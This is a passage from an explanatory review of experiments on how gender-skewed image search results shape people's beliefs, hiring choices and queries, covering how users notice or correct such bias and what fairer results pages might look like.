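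The example also shows a change that the pictures don't cause. The person who started at 30% moves up slightly even after seeing only men, and someone who started at 80% would drop to 78.6% even after seeing only women. Extreme first answers tend to include some error that people don't repeat, so second answers drift toward the middle. Comparing only the answers before and after could make this drift look like an effect of the pictures.

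Participants' first estimates were already good, with the real shares explaining about 72% of the variation in them (R² = 0.717), so participants had little to learn from the pictures. However, R² measures how closely the estimates follow the real differences between occupations, and it would be just as high if everyone guessed ten points too high for every occupation.

The paper doesn't report how many people took part in this experiment. The two-week gap made people less likely to remember their first answer, but it came before they saw the pictures, so it doesn't show that the effect lasted. Kay and colleagues claim only a short-term shift.

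### Feeling that one belongs

Someone can know how many women work in a field and still feel out of place there. The second study in *An Image of Society* showed people search results with different proportions of women and people of colour, then measured their impressions of the occupation and their sense of belonging in it. Both proportions affected these responses, as did the participants' own gender and race.

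A study that doesn't analyze women's and men's responses separately can miss the effect of images on both groups. If a more balanced set of pictures raised women's sense of belonging by half a point and lowered men's by the same amount, the average change would be zero in a study with equal numbers of women and men. Even when an experiment does find a change in people's sense of belonging, it doesn't show that the pictures would affect what they choose to study or where they apply for a job.

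### Chandlers, drapers, perukers and lapidaries

Vlasceanu and Amodio tested how pictures affect people who have no opinion yet, using four jobs that few Americans know: chandler, draper, peruker (wigmaker) and lapidary (gem cutter). In their Study 3, 130 people in the United States saw a mocked-up page of Google Images results for each job. The page showed either 90% or 50% men, the shares the researchers had found in results for "person" in countries such as Hungary and Iceland. Each participant saw a randomly chosen version for each job, so the same person could see both.

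Participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job, both before and after seeing the pictures. Afterwards they also said which was more likely to be hired, and chose between photographs of a male and a female applicant. The table shows how often they answered "a woman" or chose the woman. The paper gives the figures in the second row. The others are calculated from its test statistics, assuming each version of the page received half of the 520 answers.

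| Question | Page with 90% men | Page with 50% men |
|---|---|---|
| Who is more likely to do this job? (before) | 36% | 39% |
| Who is more likely to do this job? (after) | 31% | 58% |
| Who is more likely to be hired? | 27% | 56% |
| Which applicant would you hire? | 39% | 64% |

One page of pictures produced a 25-point difference in hiring choices, but most of the change in beliefs came from the balanced pages. People initially assumed that a peruker was probably a man. The balanced pages overturned that assumption, while the pages with 90% men did not change it significantly. Study 3 is therefore better evidence that balanced pictures can weaken a male default than that biased pictures strengthen one.

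Study 4, with 137 people, compared pages of 90% men with pages of 70% women. This time the mostly male pages made answers more male, by about 11 points, while the mostly female pages made them more female by about 32. A smaller shift toward men is to be expected, since people who already lean toward "a man" have less room to move in that direction. Study 5, with 128 people, replicated these results and also asked participants to choose an applicant. They chose the woman about 33 points more often after seeing the mostly female pages than after the mostly male ones.

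Unlike the belief results, the hiring results have no baseline, because every participant saw pictures before choosing applicants. It is therefore impossible to tell how much the mostly male pages hurt women's chances and how much the other pages helped them. Even after seeing balanced pages, participants chose the woman nearly two times in three. The task was also very different from real recruitment, because participants had only a photograph of each applicant and no one was actually hired.

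### Did the belief cause the hiring choice?

Vlasceanu and Amodio argue that the pictures changed people's idea of a typical worker, and that this idea then changed whom they hired. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate step.

The balanced pages raised the share of "a woman" answers by 0.27. Among people who had seen the same kind of page, those who answered "a woman" were 0.61 more likely to choose the female applicant. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

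0.27 × 0.61 ≈ 0.16

The total effect on hiring was about 0.25, and the belief mediated roughly 66% of it, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 47% to 92%.

The analysis assumes that no other factor led people both to answer "a woman" and to choose the woman. People were assigned pictures at random, but they drew their own conclusions from them. Someone who generally favours women might give both answers for that reason, and someone who has just said that perukers are usually women might pick the woman to be consistent. Either would inflate the 0.61 and therefore the indirect effect. The regressions also seem to treat the 520 choices as independent, though only 130 people made them, which could make the results look more precise than they are.

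A stronger test would change the belief in some other way, for example by telling participants that 60% of perukers are women, and then measure whether their hiring choices changed with it.

### Why unfamiliar jobs may enlarge the effect

The researchers chose unfamiliar jobs deliberately, to isolate how a new belief forms. The drawback is that the pictures were almost the only information participants had. Suppose people treat what they already know as if it were a number of earlier pictures, *m*, and average it with the *n* new ones. The weight they give to the new pictures is then:

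weight = *n* / (*n* + *m*)

In Kay and colleagues' equation, the new pictures have a weight of 0.070 and the first estimate has a weight of 0.803, so the pictures have about 8% of the combined weight. Each set had eight pictures, so people acted as if they had already seen about 92 pictures of each occupation (*m* ≈ 92). For a job they have never heard of, *m* is close to zero and the new pictures get close to 100% of the weight, even if people are neither prejudiced nor careless.

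Asking people to choose between "a man" and "a woman" can also exaggerate a change in belief. If someone's estimate of the share of women among perukers rises from 45% to 55%, their answer switches from "a man" to "a woman". When many people start near the middle, a modest change in belief can produce a large change in the share who answer "a woman". Results for chandlers and lapidaries may therefore greatly overstate how much a page of pictures would affect hiring for nurses or engineers.

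### Searching for images instead of text

Guilbeault and colleagues let people search for themselves, whereas in all the experiments above the researchers decided which pictures participants saw. In March 2022 they recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans, of whom 423 completed one of the three main versions of the task. One group searched Google Images for occupations and uploaded a picture of each. Another searched Google News and uploaded a written description of each. Each person in these two groups did this for 22 occupations chosen at random from a list of 54. A control group searched for unrelated things such as "apple" and "guitar".

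After each upload, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation on a slider from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The main outcome was the strength of the association, regardless of its direction, so −0.4 and 0.4 both counted as 0.4. The uploaded pictures were more gendered than the texts by 0.42 on average. The ratings differed much less, with associations 0.06 stronger in the image group than in either the text group or the control group.

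If the slider is read as a share of workers, which is only a rough conversion, the average difference of 0.06 equals three percentage points. For the occupation "model", the paper's example, the average rating was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group, a difference five times as large.

The text and control groups differed by only 0.001, which suggests that reading about occupations didn't strengthen gender associations. However, a test of whether the groups were equivalent could rule out only differences of 0.11 or more, almost twice the effect of the images.

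The result is credible as a comparison of images with text, because the experiment randomly assigned participants to search for one or the other and replicated an earlier experiment by the same team. But it doesn't show the effect of bias in the images. Texts can leave gender out, so even perfectly representative images would have been more gendered than the news. Testing the effect of bias would require another group to search a version of Google Images with corrected gender proportions.

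Participants also chose which picture to upload. The gender balance of the uploads for an occupation correlated closely with the ratings (r = 0.79), but someone who already thinks of nurses as women may upload a picture of one for that reason. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the results were similar for women and men, although people reported stronger associations when their picture showed someone of their own gender.

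### Did the effect last?

After the searches, participants took an implicit association test. It measures how quickly people sort words when "male" shares a key with science and "female" with liberal arts, compared with the opposite pairing. People who sort faster with the first pairing score higher, which researchers interpret as a stronger automatic association.

| Comparison | Difference in score | p-value |
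|---|---|---|
| Images and control | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| Images and text | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Text and control | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The image group scored significantly higher than the control group but not significantly higher than the text group. The text group's average was about halfway between the other two. The test therefore doesn't clearly show that images affect automatic associations more than text does.

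When participants retook the test three days later, only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. Guilbeault told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the effect is "not a flash in the pan". That is a strong conclusion to draw from this measure, because psychologists disagree about how reliable the test is. Guilbeault and colleagues also found its results less stable across their two studies than the slider ratings, and they call the implicit results suggestive. The claim about images also requires a difference between the image and text groups, which a comparison with the control group doesn't establish.

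### Pictures and estimates of age

Guilbeault and colleagues later tested whether image searches affect beliefs about age. The experiment used the same 54 occupations, and 459 Americans completed it. One group uploaded a picture for each occupation, labelled the person's gender and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. The control group uploaded pictures of unrelated things before making the same kind of estimate.

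The headline result is that people who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an average age 5.46 years lower than people who uploaded a picture of a man. The comparisons with the control group suggest a smaller gap. Estimates were 1.75 years below the control group's after a picture of a woman and 0.64 years above it after a picture of a man:

1.75 + 0.64 = 2.39 years

According to the paper, the 5.46-year gap holds occupation constant, but the two results are hard to reconcile, possibly because the larger figure still reflects which jobs people illustrated with women. For example, fashion models are younger than chief executives, regardless of what people have just searched for.

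A further analysis adjusts for both the occupation and the participant. In the control group, people who thought an occupation was mostly female estimated the average age of its workers to be 2.15 years lower than people who thought it was mostly male. In the image group, the gap between those who uploaded women and those who uploaded men was 0.84 years larger, or about three years. So most of the gap existed without any pictures of the occupations, and searching may have added less than a year. Even this comparison isn't fully experimental, because people chose whether to upload a woman or a man.

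According to the abstract, googling images also amplifies bias in "hiring preferences", but the main evidence presented for this doesn't test it. Control participants gave higher ideal hiring ages for occupations they considered more male (r = 0.58). They had seen no pictures of the occupations, so the correlation can't show an effect of seeing them. It also compares different jobs, so it could result from a high ideal age for chief executives and a low one for dancers, even if everyone wanted the women and men in each job to be equally old.

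### How many women are in parliament?

The largest shifts in people's numerical estimates come from research on politics. In *Finding the white male*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2024) followed their audits of parliamentary image searches with two experiments. In the first, 304 participants in the United States and 303 in the United Kingdom looked for at least 20 seconds at a screenshot of Google Images results for the House of Representatives or the House of Commons. It showed either equal numbers of women and men or one woman for every nine men. Participants estimated the percentage of women in the chamber before and after seeing the screenshot.

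In both countries, the mostly male results lowered estimates by about 11 points relative to the balanced ones. People who saw the balanced results were almost exactly right on average, while those who saw the mostly male results guessed 10.9 points too low. The difference is 0.93 standard deviations, large by the usual standards of psychology.

People who saw the balanced screenshots, which showed 50% women, didn't conclude that half of the members were women. They seem to have combined the pictures with what they already knew, which fits the weighting model. In that model, the pictures count for about 28% of the estimate (an 11-point change in the estimate divided by a 40-point change in the share of women pictured).

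The second experiment, with 781 Americans, left out the first estimate so that people wouldn't anchor on it. Estimates of women's share were 11.5 points lower after people saw the mostly male pictures, nearly the same result as in the first experiment. The second experiment also varied race, and pictures with few non-white politicians lowered estimates of their share by 7.5 points.

Rohrbach and colleagues also tested whether these lower estimates affect political attitudes. In the first experiment, participants rated women's chances of getting elected compared with men's, from −5 to 5, and indicated on a five-point scale whether people like them have a say in government. Through the lower estimates, the mostly male pictures had an indirect effect of −0.17 on women's perceived chances and −0.19 on people's sense of having a say. Both effects were statistically significant but small. The second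 experiment showed the same pattern with different measures, including one in which people ranked the chances of candidates with typically male or female names.

As in the hiring study, only the pictures were assigned at random, so people's estimates and attitudes could share another cause. For example, someone who is pessimistic about politics might both guess that there are few women in parliament and feel unheard. The pictures might also influence attitudes in the opposite direction by some other route, so the indirect effect may differ from the overall effect.

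The more serious limitation is the choice of pictures. One woman for every nine men is much more lopsided than what Google returned. The audits found no significant difference between women's share of the pictures and their share of seats in the House of Representatives, and a gap of 5.8 points for the US Senate. If the effect is proportional, a gap that size would lower estimates by:

5.8 × 0.28 ≈ 1.6 points

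### Comparing the effects

The table compares the experiments that varied the share of women in the pictures. The last column shows each change scaled to a ten-percentage-point difference in that share.

| Experiment | Women in the pictures | What participants judged | Change in answers | Change per 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | 0% to 100% | Women's share of a familiar job | 7 | 0.7 |
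| Rohrbach and colleagues, US sample | 10% or 50% | Women's share of the House | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| Rohrbach and colleagues, second experiment | 10% or 50% | Women's share of the House | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Vlasceanu and Amodio, Study 3 | 10% or 50% | Likelier gender for an unfamiliar job | 27 | 6.8 |
| Vlasceanu and Amodio, Study 3 | 10% or 50% | Which applicant to hire | 24.6 | 6.2 |
| Vlasceanu and Amodio, Study 5 | 10% or 70% | Which applicant to hire | 33 | 5.5 |

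The top three rows show changes in people's estimates of a percentage, while the bottom three show changes in the share of answers that favoured a woman, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. Even within the top three, the largest change is four times the smallest.

These rates allow a rough guess at the effect of real search results. In the occupation audits, women's share of the pictures was 3.5 to 8 points below their share of the workforce. One look at such results would lower a viewer's estimate of women's share of an occupation by 0.2 to 0.6 points at Kay and colleagues' rate, or by 1 to 2.3 points at Rohrbach and colleagues' rate. The effect would be larger for occupations with much larger gaps.

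### Why one experiment found almost nothing

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found no measurable change in beliefs about women after people saw a page of search results with stereotypical mistakes, such as pictures of women with no oven in them in results for "oven". With their sample size, they would probably have detected an effect as large as the one on estimates of women in parliament, but they could easily have missed one as small as the effect for familiar occupations.

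Familiarity probably explains part of the difference. Adults have spent decades seeing who cooks at home, and three mistaken pictures add almost nothing to that experience. Most people know less about who sits in a parliament, and nearly everyone knows less about lapidaries. The effects in the table increase roughly in this order.

What each study measured may matter even more. People who see results for "House of Representatives" can reasonably take the pictures as a sample of its members, and the researchers then asked about its membership. A woman who appears by mistake in a search for "oven" is evidence about the software, not about who uses ovens. Wang and colleagues also measured general attitudes, such as how warm or competent people consider women, which are even less related to what the pictures show.

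Results within the other studies support this explanation. Participants who lowered their estimates of women in parliament by 11 points showed only slight indirect effects on their political attitudes. In the 2024 search experiment, slider ratings of the same occupations differed clearly between the image and text groups, but scores on the implicit test of science and liberal arts did not. In both studies, the effect was weaker or less certain when the question was less directly related to what the pictures showed. The hiring choices for unfamiliar jobs are an exception, perhaps because participants had little else to base them on.

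The amount of exposure explains less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues showed a single page with three mistakes, but viewing a single screenshot for 20 seconds was enough to change people's estimates of women's representation in parliament. How skewed the page is could still matter, since 90% men is a much clearer pattern than three errors among eight pictures.

All these studies took their main measurements in the same session in which participants saw the pictures, so differences in delay can't explain why the results disagree. Apart from the implicit test after three days, the experiments provide no evidence that an effect outlasted the session.

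Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Vlasceanu and Amodio asked the same people the same question before and after the pictures, and many of them saw one page full of men and another with an even split, which would have made the purpose fairly easy to guess. Kay and colleagues hid their purpose more carefully, with a two-week gap and distracting questions, and found the smallest effect. But Rohrbach and colleagues' estimates fell just as much when they dropped the first question, so asking twice can't be the main reason for that result. Asking participants at the end what they thought the study was about, and analysing separately those who guessed, would help show whether guessing affected the results.

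### Could small effects add up?

Kay and colleagues point to cultivation theory, which holds that long exposure to television gradually shapes how people see the world. Image search could have a similar effect. Suppose each look at a set of results closes 8% of the remaining gap between a person's estimate of the share of women and the share shown, and the person forgets nothing and learns nothing from other sources. After ten looks, their estimate would have moved 57% of the way toward the share shown (1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57).

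Real exposure probably has a weaker effect, because people also meet nurses and engineers, and each new picture should matter less as experience builds up. The accuracy of participants' first estimates in 2015 also suggests that years of biased media hadn't badly distorted their sense of which jobs women do. A direct test would need to follow people through repeated searches over weeks or months, and no experiment here did that.

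If people simply average what they see, the distortion is also limited, because pictures can shift an accurate estimate only as far as the share they show. For most occupations in the audits, that share is close to the real one, so the possible shift is small. For "CEO" in 2013, women were 11% of the people in the results and 27% of actual chief executives, so the largest possible shift would have been 16 percentage points. This limit doesn't apply to a person's sense of belonging, because it has no correct value to measure a shift from.

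## Do users correct the bias when they search, choose images or report problems?

In ordinary use, people mostly don't correct the bias. When they choose a picture to illustrate an occupation, they tend to pick someone of the gender that dominates it, and they rate a page of results higher when it fits the stereotype. They add words such as "female" to a query mainly when they are already looking for someone who defies the stereotype. Public complaints can change results, and one did in 2016, but the change was not really a correction. Much of the evidence on queries and relevance comes from text search, and there is little evidence on whether people edit biased tags.

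### Choosing a picture for a presentation

In the third study of their 2015 paper, Kay and colleagues re-ranked Google's pictures to make artificial result sets of eight. Each occupation had up to seven versions: all men, all women, half and half, the proportions in Google's results, the proportions in the workforce, and the reverse of each of those two. The researchers used an uneven version only if they had enough pictures to make its reverse. If gender did not affect selection, pictures of women and men would therefore each have the same one-in-eight chance of being chosen in any occupation.

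Each participant saw only one version per occupation, which made the manipulation harder to spot. Participants chose one picture for a hypothetical business presentation, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the whole set matched the search term.

The researchers used logistic regression to predict which pictures people chose. The main predictor was the share of workers in the occupation who have the same gender as the person in the picture, and its coefficient was 0.928. If two pictures show genders that make up 90% and 10% of an occupation, the difference is:

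0.928 × (0.9 − 0.1) ≈ 0.74

odds ratio: e^0.74 ≈ 2.1

The odds that a participant chose a picture roughly doubled when it showed the majority gender. The standard error of 0.414 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 4.0 for the odds ratio, so the true effect could be slight or very large. The effect did not differ significantly between pictures of women and men, or between female and male participants. Including these differences in the model gives odds ratios between 1.7 and 2.2.

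The effect of a doubling depends on the mix of men and women on the page. Take an occupation that is 90% male, and suppose people are twice as likely to choose any given picture of a man as any given picture of a woman. From a page with equal numbers, about 67% of people would choose a man. From a page that matched the workforce, with nine men for every woman, about 95% would. People would therefore exaggerate the imbalance of a realistic page, but a balanced page would still lead to a larger share of women in presentation pictures than their 10% share of the occupation.

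The regression controlled for each picture's ratings on the eight adjectives from the earlier study, such as "professional" and "sexy", but only "competent" and "weird" clearly mattered. An increase of one standard deviation in the "competent" rating multiplied the odds of selection by 1.6, and the same increase in the "weird" rating multiplied them by 0.6. Raising the gender's share from 10% to 90% thus mattered about as much as 1.7 standard deviations of apparent competence.

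These controls could make the estimate too low or too high. If raters marked down female builders because they were women, controlling for competence removes part of the preference for men from the estimate. But as few as three people rated each picture, so the controls are rough and some real differences in quality may remain. Position could also matter, because the pictures appeared in Google's original order and the model doesn't account for it. In male-dominated occupations, the pictures of women probably came from further down the ranking and so appeared later on the page. If people favored earlier pictures, this would look like a preference for the stereotype, though with only eight pictures the effect was probably small.

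The study found no detectable difference between women's and men's choices, but it could not rule out a substantial one because the standard error for this comparison was 0.594, larger than the standard error for the main effect.

The participants had to illustrate an occupation for an audience, and a typical picture does that quickly. The instructions gave them no reason to think about fairness, and most people making a slide aren't given one either. Their choices therefore aren't evidence that they wanted to exclude anyone.

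### Do people mark down stereotyped results?

Kay and colleagues found a stronger preference for the stereotype when participants rated the whole page. If *w* is women's share of the occupation, replacing an all-male page with an all-female one changed the log odds of a higher rating by:

−2.255 + 5.321 · *w*

Where women are 10% of the workers, this is −1.72, so the all-female page had only 0.18 times the odds of a higher rating. Where they are 90%, it is 2.53, and the all-female page had about 13 times the odds. In a balanced occupation, the difference was not significant. (The equation is for female participants, and men's ratings did not differ significantly.)

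Pages with a less extreme gender balance have smaller effects. In the occupation with 10% women, raising women's share of the page from 10% to 50% would halve the odds of a higher rating, while raising it from 10% to 20% would cut them by about 16%.

But the equation assumes that each added woman changes the rating by the same amount. For a job with 10% women, the predicted rating therefore keeps rising as the number of women falls, and an all-male page scores highest even if people actually prefer a page with exactly 10% women. The ratings show that people like pages that lean the same way as the occupation, but not whether they prefer an exaggerated page to an accurate one.

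Two studies examined similar questions in text search. In *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?*, Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022) tested whether the gender in a document affects how relevant people find it. They used six neutral queries, including "how to become ceo" and "how to easily clean at home". Each query had a relevant and an irrelevant document, each in a version about women and a version about men. Fifty people in the United States rated each combination from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

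For the relevant documents, five of the six differences matched the stereotype, but none was statistically significant. The largest was for cleaning, where the version about women averaged 2.10 and the version about men 1.76 (p = 0.053). If gender had no effect, at least five of the six differences would still match the stereotype about 11% of the time.

For the irrelevant documents, by contrast, the version about men scored higher for all six queries, including those about cleaning and childcare. Only the difference for the plus-size clothing query was significant (p = 0.048), and it went against the stereotype that associates appearance with women. One significant result in 12 tests is not much more than chance would produce.

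The study could easily have missed a moderate effect. With 50 ratings per version, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 points, which is large on a scale from 0 to 3. A further test compared only ten female and ten male raters. Krieg and colleagues call female stereotypes "significantly influential" in the introduction, which is stronger than the results support, but describe only a possible tendency in the discussion. The experiment gives no sign that people penalise stereotyped documents, and only weak signs that they favour them.

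The other study, *Users' Perception of Search Engine Biases and Satisfaction* (Han, Shah and Saelid, 2021), looked at diversity in general, not gender. Participants saw a real page of Bing results beside an artificial page with more diverse results. Overall, they preferred the original because they wanted results that were consistent and relevant to the query. People who don't object to diversity can therefore still prefer a less diverse page because they find it more relevant. This problem may be smaller in image search, since a photograph of a female engineer is as relevant to "engineer" as one of a male engineer.

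### Which words people add to a query

A user who dislikes a page of male engineers can search for "female engineer" instead. In *Show me a "Male Nurse"!*, Kopeinik, Mara and colleagues (2023) studied when people specify gender in text searches. They expected searchers to mention gender mainly when it is unexpected, as caption writers tend to do.

In the main study, participants in the UK saw eight short documents, one at a time, and for each wrote a query meant to bring it to the top of the results. The documents came in versions about women, about men and about people in general. One person might see an article on parental leave for "working moms" and another the same article for "working dads". The table gives the share of queries that mentioned gender, for the 214 participants in the control group.

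| Topic | Document defies the stereotype | Document fits the stereotype | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically female, such as childcare | 87% | 52% | 35 |
| Stereotypically male, such as careers | 84% | 34% | 50 |
| All | 86% | 43% | 43 |

People usually mentioned gender when looking for an article about female chief executives, but usually left it out when looking for one about male chief executives, writing something like "how to be a ceo". Men left out the gender of male subjects more often than women did. For documents about men on stereotypically male topics, men mentioned gender 28% of the time, compared with 48% for women.

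The pattern is convincing, but the gap is probably smaller in general. In a pilot with 15 documents and 224 Americans, it was only 19 points. For the main study, the researchers kept the eight documents with the largest gaps. This selection favours documents that strongly evoke a stereotype, and others whose gaps were large by chance.

For documents that didn't specify a gender, the case most relevant to correction, only 1.7% of the control group's queries mentioned one. People therefore seem to add "female" because they are looking for a woman, and hardly ever to balance results for a neutral topic. However, the task gave them little reason to do so, since they had to find a particular document and never saw a skewed page. Gleason and colleagues' log of real image searches could show how often people specify gender, but the team removed such queries before its analysis.

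Adding a gender word can also be a sensible search technique, whatever the user believes about nurses. Someone who has learned that "nurse" returns mostly women will write "male nurse" to save time. Kopeinik and colleagues doubt this explanation because participants who were less confident about searching named the unexpected gender slightly more often, but that correlation was only −0.145, too weak to rule the explanation out. The paper also reports that conservative participants showed more bias, but the correlation behind this claim is with naming the expected gender, as in "how men get to the top", which narrows the gap on the researchers' own measure.

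Telling people about the problem didn't reduce the bias in their queries overall. Another 186 participants first read a text about stereotypes in search results, while the control group read about how search engines work. The average gap was 43 points in both groups. When the researchers looked at women and men separately, the text had significantly increased women's gap, by 13 points, while the 11-point reduction in men's gap was not significant. The researchers had no clear reason to expect a text about stereotypes to make women's queries more biased, so this result needs replication.

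Participants expressed some interest in learning more about stereotypes in search results, with an average rating of 3.3. But the paper gives the scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 0 to 4 in another, so the rating could mean either near neutrality or clear agreement.

### How choices could feed back into ranking

Stereotypical choices could also affect later users if a search engine learns from clicks. *Measuring Gender Bias in Educational Videos* (2022) presents this feedback loop as probable but does not measure it.

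A simple calculation shows how quickly it could work. Imagine an engine that gives each gender the same share of the page as it received of the clicks, and users who are twice as likely to click on any given man as on any given woman. Starting from an even split, men's share of the page would grow like this:

50% → 67% → 80% → 89% → 94%

If the occupation were 90% male, the share of men in the results would pass 90% in the fourth round and keep rising, because nothing in the loop depends on the actual workforce. A real engine uses many other signals besides clicks, so the drift would be slower or might stop. Pictures that appear more often also collect more clicks, so an engine that uses raw totals would rank them higher still. An engine that divides clicks by the number of times a picture appeared would give the majority gender a steady advantage instead of a growing one, although even a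 steady advantage can fill the top row with that gender.

Query wording could add to the problem. Suppose 100 people want articles about male chief executives and 100 want articles about female ones. At the rates Kopeinik and colleagues found for stereotypically male topics, 66 of the first group and 16 of the second would leave gender out of the query:

66 / (66 + 16) ≈ 80%

A search engine that learned from their clicks would estimate that four in five people who use the plain query want images of men, even though equal numbers wanted men and women. Most of the people who wanted women added "female" to the query, so their clicks would affect only the results for "female ceo". Adding the word gets them the images they want but doesn't change the results for the plain query.

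No public study seems to have measured either process in image search. Participants in Kay and colleagues' experiment chose one picture to use, which is not a direct measure of clicks. A real searcher may click on several pictures before choosing, and may click on an unusual one out of curiosity. The audits of Google's occupation results are some indirect evidence against a runaway loop. If clicks had steadily pushed women out, the gap between the pictures and the workforce should have widened between 2013 and 2020, but the audits show no clear trend. They can't rule out a slower loop, or one that Google's other ranking changes counteracted.

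### Editing tags and captions

Users can correct tags more directly, since photo libraries and stock-photo sites often let them delete a bad one. There is little evidence on whether people do this for gender bias. The closest study, *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* by Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues, is about finding bias rather than fixing it. In it, 60 non-experts each used one of three interfaces to audit a captioning model for gender bias. They knew they were supposed to look for bias, unlike someone sorting holiday pictures.

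Editing tags would probably fix only some of the bias. An editor can delete "girl" from a photograph of a congresswoman, but is less likely to notice that "official" is missing. Some people might not want to remove stereotypical tags. The students who uploaded selfies, for instance, most often chose tags about appearance as representative.

### A complaint that changed the results

In April 2016, an MBA student named Rosalia compared two Google Images searches. According to The Guardian's *Do Google's 'unprofessional hair' results show it is racist?* (2016), "unprofessional hairstyles for work" returned mainly Black women with natural hair, while the "professional" version returned white women with neatly styled hair. The hairstyles were often much alike, and only the hair type and skin colour differed. Rosalia posted the comparison on Twitter, where users shared it more than 6,200 times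 in the first 24 hours.

Both searches returned mostly women, so an audit that counted only women and men would probably have found nothing unusual. The problem was easy to see because Rosalia put the pages side by side; either page alone could have looked like just a collection of hairstyles.

Many of the pictures of Black women came from blogs, articles and Pinterest boards by people protesting against racist attitudes to hair. One accompanied a post that criticised Hampton University for banning dreadlocks and cornrows. Google relied heavily on the text around a picture, so an article arguing that natural hair is not unprofessional could still link the word "unprofessional" to a photograph of it. People who objected to the stereotype had unintentionally helped produce search results that repeated it.

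The complaint affected the results in the same way. A day after the tweet spread, screenshots and memes of it were at the top of the results for "unprofessional hairstyles for work". New pages containing the phrase had displaced the old ones. Someone who searched that day would have learned about the controversy, but the new results don't show that Google had changed how it connects words with pictures.

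Otterbacher and colleagues cite the episode as a sign that the public was actively questioning search algorithms. It shows that one user can start a public debate, but famous complaints are a poor guide to how often people complain, because nobody counts the users who saw the same pages and said nothing, or whose tweets attracted no attention.

### Users as auditors

Researchers have since tried to make such discoveries depend less on luck. *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) studied how 23 people look for harmful behaviour in algorithms. Each participant first searched Google Images for about an hour while thinking aloud. They then kept a diary of possible problems on any platform for 14 days, and some later met in groups to discuss the reports.

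Participants submitted 160 reports about subjects including gender, race, age, disability and religion. They came across 74 of the problems in everyday use and found the other 86 by looking for them. One participant noticed that Facebook suggested the reaction "beautiful" only for stories that showed a woman, a feminine figure or a pet. Another searched YouTube for "game design for beginners" and kept getting recommendations that featured or targeted men.

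These numbers are weak evidence of how often people would report problems unprompted, because the researchers paid $5 per report for up to six reports. The average participant submitted about seven. Only 77 of the 160 reports (48%) both attributed the problem to an algorithm and described it as harmful.

The problems participants found depended heavily on their identity and experiences. Eleven participants referred to their own identity, and eleven drew on their relationships or conversations with others. A bisexual participant wanted the results for "weddings" to show more couples of women. A plus-size participant noticed that the results for "group of people" lacked larger bodies. Another participant searched for "gamer" after talking with a partner about how male the gaming community is. This influence of identity and experience fits Kingsley and colleagues' finding that people of marginalised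 genders and sexual orientations rated biased results as more harmful. It also means that similar users will tend to miss the same problems.

The study's researchers deliberately sought volunteers from marginalised groups. They invited every man who filled in the recruitment form but still ended up with half as many men as women. No applicant described themselves as very conservative. If public reporting attracts a similar group, companies will hear much more about some kinds of bias than others.

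Participants' own beliefs also shaped what they counted as bias. One saw no problem with the heavy makeup in results for "beautiful woman", because they felt women should wear makeup. Another thought the results for the same search represented everyone, while others complained that they showed hardly any variety in skin tone. When a page included one or two people from a minority, some participants considered it diverse and others considered it unfair. Some searched for a bias they expected and concluded, on little evidence, that they had found it. Seven took the results as a guide to reality. One saw mostly women on a page and guessed that the field must be mostly female.

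Group discussion helped with some of this. In one workshop, participants discussing the YouTube report asked about the user's age, gender, search history and ad settings, any of which could have affected the recommendations. A single user rarely has that information about someone else's report, and may not think to check it for their own.

Twelve participants described doing something themselves about pages they disliked, usually changing the query. One searched for "lesbian wedding" from the start because they were tired of seeing straight weddings. Another typed "women" instead of "beautiful women" to avoid a page of swimsuit models. After "nagging" returned mostly wives and husbands, two participants tried queries such as "man nagging" but still could not get pictures of men who nag.

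Many also wanted to tell the company, but they didn't know whom to contact or doubted it would do any good. One said they would not go out of their way to find someone to tell. Another had reported harmful posts on Facebook and Instagram and seen no result. In the workshops, some preferred to report problems to journalists, non-profit groups or advertisers, who could put pressure on a company.

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system that guides users through audits of generative AI, alone and together. They tested it in a three-week study with users and interviewed people who work on generative AI products. They concluded that the system helped users notice and think about possible harms, and describe them in ways that developers could act on. However, these users had agreed to act as auditors, so the study doesn't show that ordinary searchers would use a better reporting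 tool.

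## Can search engines and taggers reduce the bias, and do users accept the result?

Search engines can reduce gender bias by changing the model that matches words to pictures or by reordering the results. The published methods usually remove only part of the bias, and someone still has to decide what a fair results page would look like. Taggers can stop naming gender, but this leaves the bias in their other labels. There is very little evidence on whether users like corrected results. In the closest test, 17 people compared AI-generated pictures made before and after a correction, and their preferences were almost evenly split.

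### Three targets for a page of results

Kay and colleagues describe three options for an occupation search: exaggerate the stereotype (or leave an existing exaggeration alone), match the workforce's gender ratio, or show women and men about equally.

Users rate stereotyped pages higher, which is an argument for exaggerating a job's gender imbalance in image results. Exaggeration also takes little work, because pictures of the majority gender already tend to look professional, and it gives people who want a typical picture more to choose from. But over time such pages may make jobs seem more segregated than they are, and stereotypes can limit which careers people consider and affect how others treat them.

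Search engines would need only a small correction to match the workforce. In the occupation audits, women's share of the pictures was 3.5 to 8 percentage points below their share of the workforce, a difference of one or two people on a page that shows 20. The corrected page would be accurate, and few users would notice the change. But it would reproduce any inequality in the workforce, and the correction works only for queries for which official statistics exist.

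Showing equal numbers of women and men could weaken the association between an occupation and a gender. Kay and colleagues suggest that balanced pages might then stop looking odd, and users' ratings of them might recover. At first, though, balanced pages would make viewers' estimates less accurate. If women are 25% of an occupation and a viewer knows this, one balanced page would raise the viewer's estimate to about 27% at the rate in Kay and colleagues' experiment, or to 32% at the rate in the experiments on parliaments. Users would also rate the page lower. By the 2015 equation for page ratings, raising the share of women shown for this occupation from 25% to 50% lowers the odds of a higher rating by about 21%, while correcting it from 18.5% to the true 25% lowers them by only 6%.

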